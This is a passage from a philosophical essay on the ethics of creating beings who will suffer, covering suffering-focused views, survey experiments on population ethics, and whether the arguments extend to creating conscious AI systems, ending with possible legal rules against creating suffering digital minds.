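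These theories seem to imply that no life is worth living. Ajantaival replies that they imply this only about lives considered in isolation, and that we find it so hard to accept partly because we can't really imagine a life that affects nobody else. If Amy became a nurse and relieved a great deal of pain, a minimalist could say that the world was much better with her in it. But Pummer's button creates Amy without harming or benefiting anyone else, so in that case a minimalist has to say that creating her makes things worse. And if she did become a nurse, that would show only that her life was good for her patients, while most people think it would be good for Amy too.

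Ajantaival argues that minimalist theories are worth accepting despite this implication because they avoid the "Very Repugnant Conclusion". A total utilitarian must say that a world with a larger number of people in agony is better than a world of very happy people, as long as the first world also contains enough people whose lives are barely worth living. Minimalists avoid this conclusion because they think the barely good lives add nothing. But anyone who thinks that happiness in one life can't make up for agony in another can avoid it too, and can still say that Amy's happiness makes up for her own pain.

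Critics also object to the minimalist theory that only frustrated preferences matter, because it implies that one year of complete satisfaction is as good as a hundred such years, and better than a hundred years with a single preference unsatisfied. Ajantaival answers that in the real world the longer life could do far more for other people, and that if it affected nobody else, preferring the perfect year might not be so strange. But parents choosing between these lives for their child would surely choose the longer one.

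### Is happiness more than relief?

Gloor supports tranquilism with an example. You are lying half-asleep in a comfortable bed at three in the morning when you learn that the most intense pleasure of your life is available nearby. You would have to walk through the cold for a minute to get it. After two hours you would go back to sleep, and you would remember nothing when you woke up. Gloor thinks it is perfectly fine to stay in bed.

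That seems right, but tranquilism also implies, less plausibly, that getting up would make the night *worse* as far as your experiences go, because the walk would be unpleasant and the pleasure would be no better than the warm bed.

Many pleasures also don't seem to relieve anything. A walker who is quite comfortable may turn a corner and be delighted by a view she had felt no need to see. Gloor could reply that something is nearly always bothering us slightly, and that the view took her mind off it. Perhaps it did, but her delight seems much greater than any discomfort the view could have removed.

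People often accept pain for the sake of pleasure and other goods, and Gloor doesn't say they are mistaken. He distinguishes cravings from the goals people adopt on reflection, and he allows that pleasure may be one of those goals. Tranquilism covers only the value of experiences, so someone can accept it and also think that achieving our goals matters. But then, if Amy decided on reflection that 60 happy years were well worth 6 months of suffering, it is hard to see why never existing would have been better for her.

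In *Positive roles of life and experience in suffering-focused ethics*, Ajantaival (2021) considers the objection that suffering-focused views conflict with our pursuit of enjoyable experiences. He answers that such experiences often help to reduce suffering. This answer works well for an aid worker who needs a vacation, but it doesn't explain why anyone would want a pleasure that had no further use.

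### One hour of torture

A different view accepts that happiness is good and can make up for ordinary pain, but gives preventing extreme suffering priority over any amount of happiness. The essayist Brian Tomasik holds a view of this kind. His *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* (2015) begins with "necklacing", a form of killing that appeared in South Africa in the 1980s. The killers put a gasoline-filled tire around the victim and set it on fire, and the victim could take 20 minutes to die. Tomasik feels strongly that no happiness could cancel out such an experience.

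He doesn't think this is because suffering is always more intense than happiness. Evolution may have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, since an animal can lose every chance to reproduce in one moment but can't gain nearly as much at once. But he thinks another kind of mind might have pleasures as intense as torture, and that preventing the torture would still matter more.

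To test this, he imagines a button that would create one tortured person and two blissful ones, and finds it obvious that nobody should press it. People might refuse only because it seems unfair for one person to suffer while the others are happy, so he also considers a single person who alternates between an hour of torture and two hours of bliss. He suspects that more people would press this button, but he doesn't think it is much fairer. During the torture, the person would rather not exist, and in his view the later bliss never compensates her for that moment.

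Lesser pains are different because people enduring them will often agree to continue for the sake of something later. Tomasik suggests using this willingness to decide which suffering happiness can outweigh. If Amy had a bad back for 6 months and was willing throughout to put up with it for the sake of the years ahead, her happiness could make up for the pain, and it could be permissible to create her. But if she were instead tortured for one hour, and would have given up all her future happiness during that hour to make it stop, her happiness could not make up for the torture, even though the back pain would last more than 4,000 times as long.

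Magnus Vinding, who also defends suffering-focused ethics, applies the idea to the far future. A huge civilization might be mostly happy and still contain trillions of beings in constant agony. He asks whether any amount of good could outweigh that.

### Whose judgment should count?

People who have been through terrible pain sometimes say it was worth it. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks we should use people's own scales to decide how bad things are for them. He compares treating their suffering as worse than they find it to calling mushrooms bad for everyone because you dislike them.

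Tomasik replies that people don't have a single scale for weighing happiness against suffering. Someone may agree to be tortured for a large reward, regret it bitterly during the torture, and approve of the bargain again once the memory has faded. He sees no impartial way to choose between these judgments, so he sides with the person being tortured.

Several of Tomasik's readers pointed out that the same could be true of pleasure. Someone in extreme bliss might accept any amount of future suffering to make it last a little longer. If what people want at the time settles the matter, no amount of suffering could outweigh that bliss. Tomasik would not want to accept this, so he can't defend the priority of suffering just by appealing to what people want at the time. He also has to assume that agony matters more morally than bliss, which many people will agree with but which is the point in dispute.

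The consent test also depends on when the suffering comes. If Amy's bad back came in her last 6 months, she would have no later happiness to make it worth enduring, so even a mild pain might fail the test. Tomasik notices a similar problem with pinpricks. He suggests imagining that the sufferer will go on to experience all the pleasures and pains in the world, and asking whether she would accept her present pain in order to do so. He admits that this isn't entirely coherent, and that some people might still refuse because they don't care about pleasure.

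### Just above and just below the line

Any strict priority for extreme suffering needs a line between suffering that happiness can outweigh and suffering that it can't. Two almost indistinguishable pains could then fall on opposite sides of the line. Suppose two children would each have 60 years of happiness, but one would also have ten years of the milder pain and the other would have one minute of the worse pain. Strict priority could permit creating the first child but would forbid creating the second, who would have a far better life by any ordinary standard.

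Ord made a similar objection, and Tomasik replies that the line naturally falls where a person would choose to stop the pain rather than continue for a reward. This gives a reason to draw the line there, but it doesn't explain why crossing it should matter infinitely. A person who can just barely bear to go on doesn't feel much better than one who just barely can't.

It seems more plausible that suffering counts for more and more as it becomes more intense. An hour of torture could then outweigh many years of happiness. It might still be wrong to create someone who would be tortured for an hour, but some amount of happiness could be enough to make up for it.

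Strict priority may not permit many real births, either. We can stipulate that Amy will never be tortured or burned, but no parent can be sure of that about their child. Unless we ignore very small risks, the view would forbid having children at all.

### How much happiness do people ask for?

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants on how people weigh happiness against suffering. In the first, the researchers divided 474 Americans into two groups. One group imagined a world of 1,000 people, some of whom felt as if they were falling in love and the rest as if they were being tortured. On average, this group said about 76% of the people had to be happy for it to be better that the world existed.

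The other group imagined that everyone had both kinds of experience, and said that people had to be happy about 75% of the time. So the average participant would accept a life that felt like torture a quarter of the time, which is very far from strict priority. Amy suffers for less than 1% of her life. The answers for one life and for many people were almost the same, although Pummer thinks happiness justifies suffering more easily within a single life.

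In the second experiment, 356 people used a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss imaginable. Mild happiness and mild suffering were only slightly different from neutral. These are the average percentages of happy people that four separate groups asked for:

| | To outweigh extreme suffering | To outweigh mild suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme happiness | 72% | 62% |
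| Mild happiness | 82% | 65% |

These answers are hard to reconcile. One group would accept a world where 18% of people suffered as badly as anyone can imagine and the rest were barely happy. Another group wanted 62% of people to be in perfect bliss before they would accept mild discomfort for the others. If mild happiness and suffering count as +1 and −1, and the extremes as +100 and −100, average welfare is about −17 in the first world and more than +60 in the second. The participants probably weren't taking in how intense the feelings were.

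Some participants may also have assumed that torture is more intense than falling in love. To try to rule this out, the researchers told 278 new participants that the feelings were mild and equally intense, and that the people who had them would regard an hour of each, together, as exactly neutral. The average participant still asked for 60% to 62% happiness, about one and a half times as much happiness as suffering. But the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%. Those people apparently gave happiness and suffering equal weight, while the others gave suffering more weight than the people who felt it did, which is what Ord objects to.

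The wording may also have raised the averages. The researchers asked how many happy people would make a world positive overall. Reinstein reports that Stijn Bruers, one of two expert reviewers commissioned by The Unjournal, suggested that participants might also have wanted a large majority of unhappy people if asked how many would make a world negative. The other reviewer objected that an average of very different moral views may not be anyone's actual view.

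### Is it good to add a happy person?

When Caviola and colleagues asked about adding someone to a world, the difference in how participants weighed happiness and suffering disappeared. They asked 157 people to imagine a million people with neutral lives, and then one more person at +100 or −100. On a scale where 4 meant no change in the world's value, participants gave the happy addition 5.06 and the unhappy one 3.08, each about one point from the middle. In a second version with 369 people, the judgments were again symmetrical, whether the world started empty or with 10 billion people.

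The economist Dean Spears had already tested the procreation asymmetry with a more familiar story in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics* (2019), in which a couple with two children are deciding whether to have a third. In the first survey, 232 Americans said whether various facts would count ethically for or against having the child. About 74% said that a very happy life would count in favor and a miserable one against. Only 12.5% gave the answer that fits the asymmetry, that misery would count against having the child but happiness would be irrelevant. A second survey of 186 people had nearly the same results.

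Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears’s ‘The Asymmetry of Population Ethics’*, argues that participants may have had other things in mind:

- A happy child might make its parents and siblings happier.
- The couple were undecided, so learning that the child would be happy could simply have removed a worry.
- Happiness might weaken the reasons against having a child without being a reason in favor. This is close to Pummer's idea of a permitting reason, but the survey offered no such answer.

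Spears tried to address the first possibility in another survey by stating that everyone else would be equally well off either way, and this made no difference. But in that survey and a similar one, people rated a child with a particular quality of life from 0 to 10. Aaron points out that at most about 47% said even the best possible life counted in favor of having the child.

Spears (2022), in *Reply to Aaron*, accepts that the exact share is uncertain, but argues that if it takes this much philosophical care to find the asymmetry in people's answers, people may not have the intuition before they meet the theory. That is a fair point against philosophers who say the asymmetry is obvious to almost everyone. But on Aaron's third explanation, participants need not have thought of the distinction themselves. They might have had the intuition and found no matching answer on the form.

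### MacAskill, Vinding and the limits of surveys

In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill cites the 2022 experiments as part of his case that creating happy people is good. He reports that participants were as positive about adding a happy person as they were negative about adding an unhappy one. Vinding agrees that this is accurate for that question, but objects that MacAskill leaves out the results that favor an asymmetry. In one, participants demanded about three times as much happiness as suffering. In another, 789 people compared small and large civilizations. They preferred a smaller unhappy population to a larger one more strongly than they preferred a larger happy population to a smaller one, and they slightly preferred one billion happy people to ten billion.

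Vinding also cites a pilot study by the same researchers, in which 172 people considered a button that would create a new world containing 10 people who generally suffer. They said how many happy people the world would also need before they would press it. The median answer was 1,000, or 100 happy people for each one who suffers. One of the researchers replied that small changes in wording had surprisingly large effects, and described another pilot with 101 people. When the question involved a machine that creates people, participants rated creating a happy person only slightly above neutral and creating an unhappy one as extremely bad.

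Vinding is right that MacAskill's summary is incomplete. But the omitted results don't show that most people hold a suffering-focused view of the kinds described here, since participants on average thought that happiness could outweigh even torture. The wording about buttons and machines probably matters, because whether a world is better with Eve in it is a different question from whether to create her. Someone can think the world would be better with her and still deny that anyone has to press the button. An older pilot by Rozin and Royzman, which Caviola and colleagues describe, also asked about acting. All 14 participants refused to give one person a minute of intense pain to give ten others a minute of equally intense pleasure, and 13 said no number of people would be enough.

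There are other reasons not to treat popular judgments as a guide to the truth. Caviola and colleagues found that participants preferred adding more suffering people to a miserable world if this raised average happiness. Almost no philosophers accept this view, and participants gave more weight to total happiness when the researchers prompted them to reflect. In *The psychology of population ethics*, one of the researchers warns against basing policy on the reactions of people who have mostly never thought about these questions.

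Later evidence is scarce, and Reinstein searched for follow-up studies but found none. Schönegger and Grodeck (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Behaviour*, ran an online experiment with 600 people, but they were studying how people handle conflicts between their general principles about population and judgments about particular cases.

Surveys are more useful for checking what philosophers say about common opinion. Benatar supports his asymmetry partly by saying it is strange to have a child for the child's own benefit. In Spears's first survey, 79% of participants counted the child's happiness as an ethical reason to have the child. Even if Aaron is right that this figure is too high, Benatar can't assume that nearly everyone shares his judgment. Pummer's claim is safer, because Spears didn't ask whether it would be wrong for the couple not to have the child.

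## Do arguments about children apply to artificial minds?

Someone who presses Pummer's button creates Amy without a pregnancy and may not want to raise her. Few parents are in that position, but a company that builds AI systems could be, if those systems can have experiences. A *digital mind* is an artificial system with experiences, or with other mental states that matter morally for its own sake.

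Nobody knows whether digital minds exist or could exist. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, thinks consciousness probably arises only in living things, because it evolved to help them stay alive. He says in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) that AIs do not feel or suffer. Hoel and Aguirre argue in *The Rights Monster* (2026) that the architecture of current artificial neural networks makes them unlikely to be conscious, but they don't rule out artificial consciousness. Butlin and Lappas consider in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) what would follow if some AI agents were conscious. On one plausible view, conscious states feel good or bad when they evaluate something. If so, many conscious AI agents would be able to suffer, since agents tend to evaluate their actions and circumstances.

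Experiments may not settle whether an AI system is conscious. Naaman and Pasquale (2026), in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, point out that a test can measure some quality of a system, but people still have to decide whether that quality amounts to consciousness. Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, writes that there are hundreds of theories of consciousness and no agreement about which is right. Some researchers have tried to combine the theories into a single probability that a system is conscious, but Hoel reports that the latest attempt can give anything from 1% to 80%, depending on the assumptions. Crane (2026), in *Could 'real existing AI' be sentient?*, disputes the philosopher Jonathan Birch's case for taking future AI sentience seriously, objecting that Birch doesn't adequately distinguish simulating a mind from copying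 one.

If Suleyman is right, arguments about creating beings who suffer don't apply to AI. But if there is a real chance that he is wrong, developers face some of the same questions as parents. Hoel and Aguirre add that even a conscious AI might lack the unified, lasting consciousness that they think personhood requires. That matters for whether it should have a person's legal rights, but a mind can suffer without being a person, an assumption that underlies the laws on dog breeding.

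### Could developers leave out the pain?

A developer might be able to create a digital mind whose life contains no pain, which no parent can promise a child. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, observe that evolution gave us pleasure and pain because they made our ancestors more likely to reproduce, not to make us happy. We stop enjoying food when we are full, and we get bored with almost anything that stays the same. Digital minds might feel intense pleasure for as long as they liked, without disease, aging or the other painful parts of human life. Evolution seems not to have given us any pleasure as intense as the pain of the worst torture, but designers might give digital minds such pleasures.

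If a good life consists of getting what you want, it might be even easier to arrange. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a mind that wants only for there to be at least fourteen stars, or for someone to press a particular red button at least once. Most people would doubt that such a mind had a wonderful life. But Shulman and Bostrom think virtual reality could also supply close equivalents of the things people want, including love, knowledge and achievement.

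It's less clear that developers could remove pain and still have a useful system. Conklin (2023), in *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?*, suggests that an AI spread across millions of devices might not need pain. Animals evolved pain to signal damage to their bodies, which would matter much less to a mind with backup copies. But developers often train AI systems with rewards, and Conklin thinks a system might come to respond to these with something like pleasure. If so, it might respond to penalties with something like pain. And if Butlin and Lappas are right about evaluation, an agent that judges some outcomes to be bad may feel bad about them.

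If developers can leave out the pain, they have less excuse than parents for including it. Pummer and Harman think Amy's happiness can't justify her suffering when her creator could instead make Bobby, who would be just as happy and feel no pain. A couple whose embryos all carry a disease don't have that option, but a developer who can change the design usually does, though perhaps at some expense.

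The possibility of painless minds has also led to a dispute about anti-natalism. Gould (2021), in *Future minds and a new challenge to anti-natalism*, argued that future minds very unlike ours might not be harmed by coming into existence, and that the good in their lives might outweigh the harms of human lives today. Humanity can develop such minds only if people keep having children, so the good in those future lives could help justify having children now.

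In *Future minds are not a challenge to anti-natalism*, Lougheed (2023) replied that Gould had misunderstood Benatar. Lougheed reads the asymmetry argument as saying that creating someone who will experience any harm at all is unjustified, whatever good other lives contain. Couples who have children today would therefore be acting wrongly even if their descendants built minds that never suffer. He also considers two readings of Gould that allow the good in some lives to be weighed against the harm in others, and argues that they fail too.

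Lougheed's reading is a little too strict, because Benatar accepts that other people's interests can outweigh a minor harm such as a pinprick. But the harms of a human life are much greater. Also, if humanity died out before building any painless minds, nobody would be deprived of their happiness, so on Benatar's view nothing would offset the harm to human children. Gould's argument can therefore persuade only people who already reject Benatar's asymmetry, and most of them didn't need it to think that having children is permissible.

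Benatar's asymmetry argument gives no reason against creating the painless minds themselves, since they would be like Eve. Chomanski (2021), in *Anti-natalism and the Creation of Artificial Minds*, agrees that anti-natalists can consistently permit the creation of some conscious AIs. He also found that three arguments against creating AI that might be conscious would each, if applied consistently, make having children morally problematic at best. Anyone who opposes creating digital minds but has no objection to having children therefore needs to find a relevant difference between the two.

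### Making a mind in order to use it

Artificial minds may differ from children in why they are created. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company called OpenMind that builds a working computer model of a human brain and names it Emma. The company then aligns Emma by changing and testing her until her goals fit human values. By the end, she is conscious, and her mental abilities at least match those of a normal adult.

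Bradley and Saad list several ways in which creating Emma differs from having a child. The company OpenMind creates her because she will be useful, and has no plan to love her or to make her happy for her own sake. It can foresee that aligning her will harm her and that the harm won't be mainly for her benefit. She also goes through many millennia of mental processing during alignment, so the harm is far greater than in a typical human life. The company may have to create and destroy many other Emmas to get one that is aligned.

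OpenMind also lacks a parent's interest in having a child. Raising children is an important part of many people's lives, but a company has no welfare, so creating Emma can't make it better off. It can't easily appeal to the freedom to procreate either, since it admits that Emma could be dangerous to humanity and would restrict *her* freedom to procreate as a precaution. Bradley and Saad think all this makes it plausible that OpenMind wrongs Emma by creating her, and that people can agree without sympathizing with anti-natalism.

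OpenMind would fail Weinberg's two tests for procreation, since it doesn't want to raise and love Emma and has no interest in parenthood to weigh against the risk to her. But some items on Bradley and Saad's list are more convincing than others. Even if a company has no welfare, its customers do. If Emma could cure a common disease, the patients' interest in having her exist would be at least as important as most people's interest in becoming parents. It might still be wrong to make her suffer for the patients' sake, but the reason couldn't be that others had little to gain.

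A company's motive for creating a mind also seems less important than how it treats that mind. Couples have sometimes had children because they needed help on a farm, and have loved them anyway. A selfish motive is worrying mainly because it can lead to bad treatment. A company that created a mind to do work would have a reason to keep it working even when the work made it miserable.

The foreseen harm is the strongest item. Amy's creator can spare her the 6 months of suffering only by not creating her, but OpenMind does most of the harm to Emma after she exists, and could stop. A couple who planned to beat their child couldn't defend having the child by saying its life would still be worth living, because they could have the same child and not beat it. OpenMind might answer that an unaligned Emma would be too dangerous to run, so its only real choice was to harm her or not create her. But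 since OpenMind doesn't need to create anyone, this seems a better argument for not creating Emma than for harming her.

A company that knew how to align digital minds without hurting them, and could be trusted to treat them well afterwards, would avoid much of this criticism. But it would still be creating them to be useful, and Butlin and Lappas report that philosophers disagree about whether even this is permissible. Petersen argues that we may create AI systems and train them to be willing servants, while Schwitzgebel and Garza disagree.

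### Would a digital mind be glad to exist?

A willing servant would presumably say that it was happy to have been created, as parents hope their children will. Lang thinks this hope explains why having children is different from creating sentient AI. Lang defends "anti-AI-natalism", the view that it is wrong to create sentient AI because of the risks to the AI itself. The argument starts from Shiffrin's objection to imposing harm on people who haven't consented. Lang thinks the objection fails for children, because parents can reasonably expect their child to endorse having been created, and to do so without being deluded. Lang thinks it succeeds for sentient AI, because we can't reasonably expect the same of it.

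The evidence about children and digital minds certainly differs. Billions of people have lived, and most of those whom researchers have asked say they are happy. We have no such record for digital minds. If a digital mind did say it was glad to exist, its developers might have trained it to say so, just as the experimenters may have wired Weinberg's Peeps to approve of their own suffering. Suleyman makes a similar point about Claude, an AI model that Anthropic trains on a document describing its moral status as deeply uncertain. Suleyman says that when Claude then expresses uncertainty about its moral status, this isn't evidence of anything. Gratitude or complaints that came from training wouldn't be evidence either.

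However, endorsement is not consent, as Singh points out, and that applies to children as well. If Shiffrin is right that imposing serious harm for a pure benefit requires consent, it isn't obvious why it should be enough for parents to expect that their child will later endorse its life. Lang's argument also depends on how little we know about what artificial minds would think of their lives. A computer model of a particular person's brain might be similar enough to that person for us to guess what it would think of its life. The argument is stronger against creating minds that are very different from ours, and it would weaken if we learned more about them.

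Weinberg answers Shiffrin by arguing that babies aren't competent to have a right to consent. This might not help developers either, because it wouldn't cover a mind that was competent from its first moment. Shulman and Bostrom note that copying a digital mind would immediately produce a fully developed one, whereas human reproduction takes nine months to produce "a drooling baby".

A competent mind could tell its creators, soon after it was created, whether it wanted to continue. If it didn't, they might be able to switch it off painlessly, which would avoid much of the fear and grief that Weinberg associates with suicide. That would be an advantage over human birth. But it wouldn't undo any earlier suffering, and it wouldn't help a mind whose training had left it unable to refuse continued existence.

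### The same mind or a different one?

Suppose a programmer can set a new system's disposition to cheerful or gloomy. Hause asks whether this choice affects only how the system will feel or also *which* system will exist. A person born in Texas could have been born in Boston, but could not have come from a different egg and sperm. Digital minds have no genes, and nobody has established which parts of a digital mind's history determine which mind it is.

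If small changes in design produce a different individual, the programmer faces a non-identity case, like Parfit's Clare. If they don't, the programmer is more like Ruth, and choosing the gloomy setting makes the same mind worse off than it would have been. Hause thinks developers would have much more leeway in the first case, provided the systems' lives were still good overall, but would do serious harm in the second.

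Developers' leeway would depend on the theory. Boonin would allow them to create the gloomy system if it would be a different mind from the alternative and have a life worth living. Pummer and Harman would object to any needless suffering in it, whether or not it was the same mind. If neither system would suffer but one would be happy for longer, Pummer would require developers to create that one only if both were the same mind.

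It may also be hard to say when a digital mind begins. Butlin and Lappas point out that training is part of how developers create an AI system, so it doesn't simply alter a being that already exists. They mention that others compare training to educating a child. If the mind exists from the start of training, training that makes it miserable harms it. If the mind appears only at the end, different training may produce a different mind.

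Clare can't give a ten-year-old different genes, but an engineer who discovers that a running system is miserable may be able to change the setting. If the mind would survive the change, leaving it miserable harms it in the ordinary comparative sense, even if it would never have existed with a different setting at the start. So the non-identity problem could excuse at most the original choice, not a later refusal to change the setting. But if the change would replace the miserable mind with another one, changing the setting would be more like ending a life than curing an illness.

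Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy of a digital mind would be a new individual or the same one running in two places. According to Hoel, companies have proposed that individual context windows could count as moral patients, meaning beings that matter morally for their own sake. A context window is roughly the text a model works with in one conversation. If each context window were a separate mind, a popular chatbot could create millions of minds a day, and almost any change to the chatbot would change which minds existed.

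### How good or bad could these lives be?

Shulman and Bostrom use the term *super-beneficiary* for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into welfare. A being could be one because it feels intense pleasure, or because it needs few resources to live, as digital minds might. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as much life. Digital minds might also think thousands or even millions of times faster than we do, and so have thousands of years of experience in one calendar year.

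Speed would make mistakes worse as well. If Amy were a digital mind running a thousand times faster than a human, her 6 months of suffering would take less than four and a half hours. An engineer who went home in the evening and noticed the problem the next morning would be too late to prevent any of it. If the engineer had started a thousand copies, they would have suffered for a total of 500 years.

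The stakes make the disagreement about happy lives much more important. People who think it is good to create happy lives may regard a future full of super-beneficiaries as immensely attractive, and a failure to create them as a catastrophe. People who agree with Narveson see no duty to create any. Nor do those who accept the procreation asymmetry, but Shulman and Bostrom say they should accept large losses to existing humans to avoid creating digital minds with extremely bad lives. Shulman and Bostrom describe another asymmetric view, on which we have no duty to fill the future with happy beings but must make sure that its total welfare isn't negative. On that view, we might have to create happy digital minds to offset miserable ones, even though this wouldn't help the miserable ones.

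Super-beneficiaries could also be bad for humans. Nicholas Agar argues that we have reason not to create them, because they would have a stronger claim to scarce resources than we do. Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which digital minds receive 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%. A total utilitarian would consider this almost as good as giving digital minds everything. Humans might also do very well, because digital minds could make the world so rich that even 0.01% would be an enormous amount. Shulman and Bostrom think the compromise should include measures to prevent extremely bad lives, even if these leave humans somewhat worse off, since humanity can thrive without creating such lives.

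Conklin argues that we should not create super-beneficiaries even if their happiness gives us some reason to. Building ever more of them would use up rare metals that they need to survive and would damage the environment, much as human population growth contributes to climate change. Conklin calls this an anti-natalist argument, but unlike Benatar's, it doesn't depend on any pain in the lives of the beings created. It would lose most of its force if cleaner and less wasteful hardware became available.

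The philosopher Thomas Metzinger is much more worried about the miserable lives. In 2021 he called for a global moratorium, until at least 2050, on research that risks creating artificial consciousness. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) quotes his warning of a "second explosion of negative phenomenology", meaning a huge increase in the world's suffering. The first was the evolution of animals that can suffer. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) links the concern to mass production, which could create suffering on a vast scale and perhaps of kinds we can't understand. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes a scenario with billions or even trillions of sentient AIs, whose suffering could exceed all that humans have ever inflicted.

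Metzinger disagrees with Shulman and Bostrom less than it seems. Shulman and Bostrom describe what designers could do with mature technology. Metzinger's moratorium covers the years until 2050, when researchers might create conscious systems without understanding what those systems feel. Somebody could support the moratorium and still hope to create very happy digital minds later. If the procreation asymmetry is right, the happy minds that nobody creates during the moratorium have no complaint. A total utilitarian would count their missing happiness as a loss, but might accept it if waiting made the much longer future afterward go better.

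The harm to existing people from a moratorium is harder to estimate. It depends on which research counts as risking the creation of consciousness. Estimates of that risk run from 1% to 80%, so one regulator might stop almost all advanced AI research and another almost none. If AI would have led to new medicines, a broad moratorium could leave some people to die of diseases those medicines would have cured.

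Hoel proposes avoiding this choice by designing AI so that theories of consciousness have as little as possible to apply to. His simplest example is a lookup table, which matches each input to a stored output and does nothing in between. He suggests making existing neural networks more like this, or breaking up their processing so that they couldn't have a unified experience. AI could then do jobs such as searching for images of child abuse with much less risk that it would suffer. Hoel expects some companies to use these designs just in case, even though they would never admit that their models might be conscious.

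Hoel's proposal is still a research program, and highly capable systems may need some of the features he wants to remove. Total utilitarians would also object that he would prevent happy digital minds along with miserable ones. But if his designs work, companies could get the labor they want from AI without creating conscious beings to do it.

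## What would each view forbid if it were written into a ban?

AI that isn't conscious can't suffer, as Hoel points out, but companies may not choose to build it. Lawmakers who wanted to protect digital minds could instead ban the creation of minds that suffer. They would then have to decide which minds to include, and the theories of procreation suggest at least four rules:

- **The any-suffering rule** forbids creating a mind that will suffer at all.
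- **The net-negative rule** forbids creating a mind whose life will contain more bad than good.
- **The avoidable-suffering rule** forbids creating a mind that will suffer if its creator could instead create one that suffers less and has a life at least as good.
- **The intent rule** forbids creating a mind in order that it suffer, or using its suffering as a means to something else.

The any-suffering rule matches what Pummer calls Same-Life Antinatalism. Gloor's tranquilism gives it some support, since on that theory happiness can't make up for any suffering. Benatar's asymmetry argument gives it only limited support, because he accepts that other people's interests can outweigh a pinprick. The net-negative rule fits the procreation asymmetry when applied to whole lives. It also fits Boonin's view that it isn't wrong to conceive a worse-off child whose life will be worth living. The avoidable-suffering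 rule follows Harman and Pummer, who think Amy's happiness can justify her suffering, but not if her creator could make Bobby instead.

The intent rule comes from a long tradition of treating intended harm as worse than merely foreseen harm. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) includes a narrow rule of this kind among its tentative principles, that nobody should create suffering digital minds for entertainment.

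Lawmakers could add a limit on extreme suffering to any of the four. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that digital minds should spend the overwhelming majority of their time above a "zero point", where life is neither good nor bad, and no time far below it. Banning any time far below zero would forbid creating a mind that would be tortured for an hour and then live a thousand happy years, which the net-negative rule might allow. The any-suffering rule already forbids everything this limit would, but lawmakers could still use the limit to set heavier penalties.

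### How the rules apply to five cases

The table applies the rules to Pummer's button cases. The last button creates Albert and Zara together, and Zara has no happiness of her own. The person pressing the button doesn't want anyone to suffer and doesn't need the suffering for any purpose.

| | Any-suffering rule | Net-negative rule | Avoidable-suffering rule | Intent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eve or nobody | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
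| Amy or nobody | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Amy when Bobby is available | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Zeke or nobody | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Albert with Zara, or nobody | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |

The rules give the same result only for Eve, who never suffers. If the only alternative to creating Amy is creating nobody, only the any-suffering rule forbids creating her. If Bobby could be created instead, the avoidable-suffering rule also forbids creating Amy, because he would be just as happy and wouldn't suffer. The net-negative rule still allows it, since a better option doesn't make Amy's life bad.

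Two of the rules allow creating Zeke, who would suffer for 60 years. The avoidable-suffering rule allows it because it compares a mind only with other minds that its creator could make, and here there are none. If lawmakers counted creating nobody as an alternative, Amy's suffering would be avoidable too, and the rule would become the any-suffering rule. Combining the avoidable-suffering rule with the net-negative rule would work better. Together they would allow creating Eve, and Amy when Bobby is not an option, and forbid the other three choices.

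The intent rule allows a researcher to create Zeke if the researcher only wants to find out whether the button works. The researcher would not be aiming at Zeke's suffering or using it, even if they knew exactly what his life would be like.

The net-negative rule applies to each mind separately, so it forbids pressing the last button because Zara's life is bad. If lawmakers added up everyone's happiness and suffering instead, Albert's 60 years would easily outweigh Zara's 6 months, and pressing the button would be legal.

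### Can a ban on all suffering exempt children?

Almost every child will suffer at some point, so the any-suffering rule would forbid having children unless lawmakers confined it to artificial minds. This limit needs a justification, because the rule would then allow somebody to create Amy as a baby but forbid creating her as a computer program with exactly the same experiences. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that two beings who function alike and feel the same have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist.

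Bostrom and Shulman think digital minds may need stricter rules on reproduction than humans do because people could copy them so easily. They also point out that a company or government may lack a parent's instincts and sympathies, and that it may be more feasible to create digital minds that achieve important goals without suffering than to create humans who do.

These are good reasons for regulation, but they don't support a ban on creating the digital Amy. Lawmakers who worry that companies won't love the minds they create can require good treatment and inspect companies for it. Those who worry about needless pain can adopt the avoidable-suffering rule. The ease of copying is a reason to limit how many minds are created, but it doesn't justify forbidding a single mind that would have one bad afternoon.

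A more promising reason for the exemption is that forbidding people to have children would deprive them of something very important, and enforcing the ban would require terrible coercion. Forbidding a company to sell a product is usually a much smaller imposition, though not always, as the example of an Emma who could cure a common disease shows.

The any-suffering rule may also have a practical advantage, since it could be easier to check whether a digital mind suffers at all than to weigh its good experiences against its bad ones. Even the simpler check would be hard. Bostrom and Shulman describe a program that controls a virtual animal and loses reward when the animal's injury sensors fire. The program could learn to cradle a hurt limb and to look for virtual opioids that dull the sensors. Scientists treat such behaviors as signs of pain in real animals.

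Bostrom and Shulman think existing training algorithms could produce behavior like an injured animal's. If that behavior is evidence of suffering, they add, the same algorithms may have morally relevant experiences when they learn mathematics or language, even without behaving that way. A cautious official enforcing the any-suffering rule might therefore have to stop much ordinary AI training.

### Pain that serves no purpose

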